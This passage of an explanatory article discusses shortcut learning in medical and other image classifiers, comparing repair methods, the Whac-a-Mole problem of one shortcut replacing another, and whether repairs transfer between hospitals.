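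Training the model on the clothing alone as well as on the full picture was the most effective method. It improved average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the class. It worked best for the square and for backgrounds strongly linked to the class, which a mask can separate from the clothing. The gains were smaller for a colour cast, which masking can't remove because it also changes the clothing.

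Penalising the model when its heatmap highlighted areas outside the clothing had less effect on its behaviour. It increased the share of the heatmap on the clothing by up to 14 points but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Even these gains may be overestimates, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method based on accuracy on images without the shortcut link.

The mask penalty did much better in the melanoma experiment. One possible reason is that it targeted the circle itself and most of the melanoma training images had no circle, so the network had plenty of examples to learn the disease from. In the clothing experiment, up to 95% of the images had the shortcut that matched their class.

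A weak shortcut may not be worth repairing. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) found that repair methods gave no substantial benefit on altered handwritten digits until the spurious cue accompanied the label in more than 85% of cases. At 95%, most methods improved AUC by about 5 to 10 points. A successful repair can also lower accuracy on data from the original source, where the shortcut still works. A hospital that compares the original and repaired models only on its own scans could therefore reject the repaired one, even if it is the better model.

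### One shortcut replacing another

Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. Suppose a classifier separates city cars from country cars using the car, the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue contributes +1 if it suggests "city" and −1 if it suggests "country". In the training data, the three cues always agree. The table shows the scores for a city car before and after a repair that stops the classifier from using the background. A positive score means "city".

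| City car (invented numbers) | Before: car + 3 × background + object | After: car + 4 × object |
|---|---|---|
| All cues agree | 5 | 5 |
| Only the background is misleading | −1 | 5 |
| Only the object is misleading | 3 | −3 |

Both versions fit the training data equally well. The repaired classifier would fully pass a test with changed backgrounds, even though it now fails on images it used to classify correctly.

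Researchers documented this effect in 2023 and named it Whac-a-Mole. *Peel, Don't Whack* points out that real data contain several shortcuts and that any set of edited training images covers only some of them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticises the usual test, which measures accuracy on images without the known shortcut, because it doesn't show whether the model has learned the intended evidence.

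A model trained not to use one shortcut doesn't always switch to another. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a model to imitate the internal layers of a second model fine-tuned on a small set of relevant data. The method still worked when the researchers added two shortcuts to skin images and chest X-rays, one linked to each diagnosis, although both shortcuts were artificial. Imitation probably helps because the second model provides an example of what to use, while a penalty only specifies what to avoid.

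*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) argues that the problem arises mainly when developers fail to identify all the shortcuts or mark them accurately. If so, better discovery would help. The broader of the two prompts in the CheXpert experiment is a step in that direction because it also flagged electrodes and printed text. The researchers did not measure whether the repaired model relied more on any remaining cue. An auditor can check this by measuring reliance on every known cue before and after the repair, then repeating the search for unknown ones.

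### Using a repaired model at another hospital

A concept's direction may differ between sites. Suppose drains at one hospital move embeddings along (1, 0), and the developer trains a readout with weights (0, 1), which ignores them. If a second hospital uses a different kind of drain that moves embeddings by (0.6, 0.8), each drain will raise the score by 0.8, and the readout will again rely on the shortcut.

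LEACE's guarantee is similarly limited to the images used to fit it. He and colleagues show that for a strong concept, the squared difference left in new images is roughly proportional to the length of the embedding divided by the number of fitting images. Fitting LEACE on four times as many images therefore halves the remaining difference. This assumes that the new images come from the same source, so more scans from the first hospital would not solve the problem of different drains at the second.

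There is little direct evidence on how well these repairs transfer. The medical experiments on LEACE, reliance penalties and Reveal2Revise all used test images from the same collections as the training images. The closest evidence comes from fairness corrections, which often failed to transfer from one hospital to another. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that early layers mostly add information about the shortcut, while later layers mostly lose information about the intended features. The details varied enough that the paper recommends choosing the layer to repair separately for each dataset and network.

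A hospital adopting a repaired pneumothorax model should therefore test it on local patients, comparing those with and without drains within each diagnosis. If drains still affect the result, the developer can re-estimate the drain direction from those patients' scans and repeat the repair, setting some patients aside for the final test.
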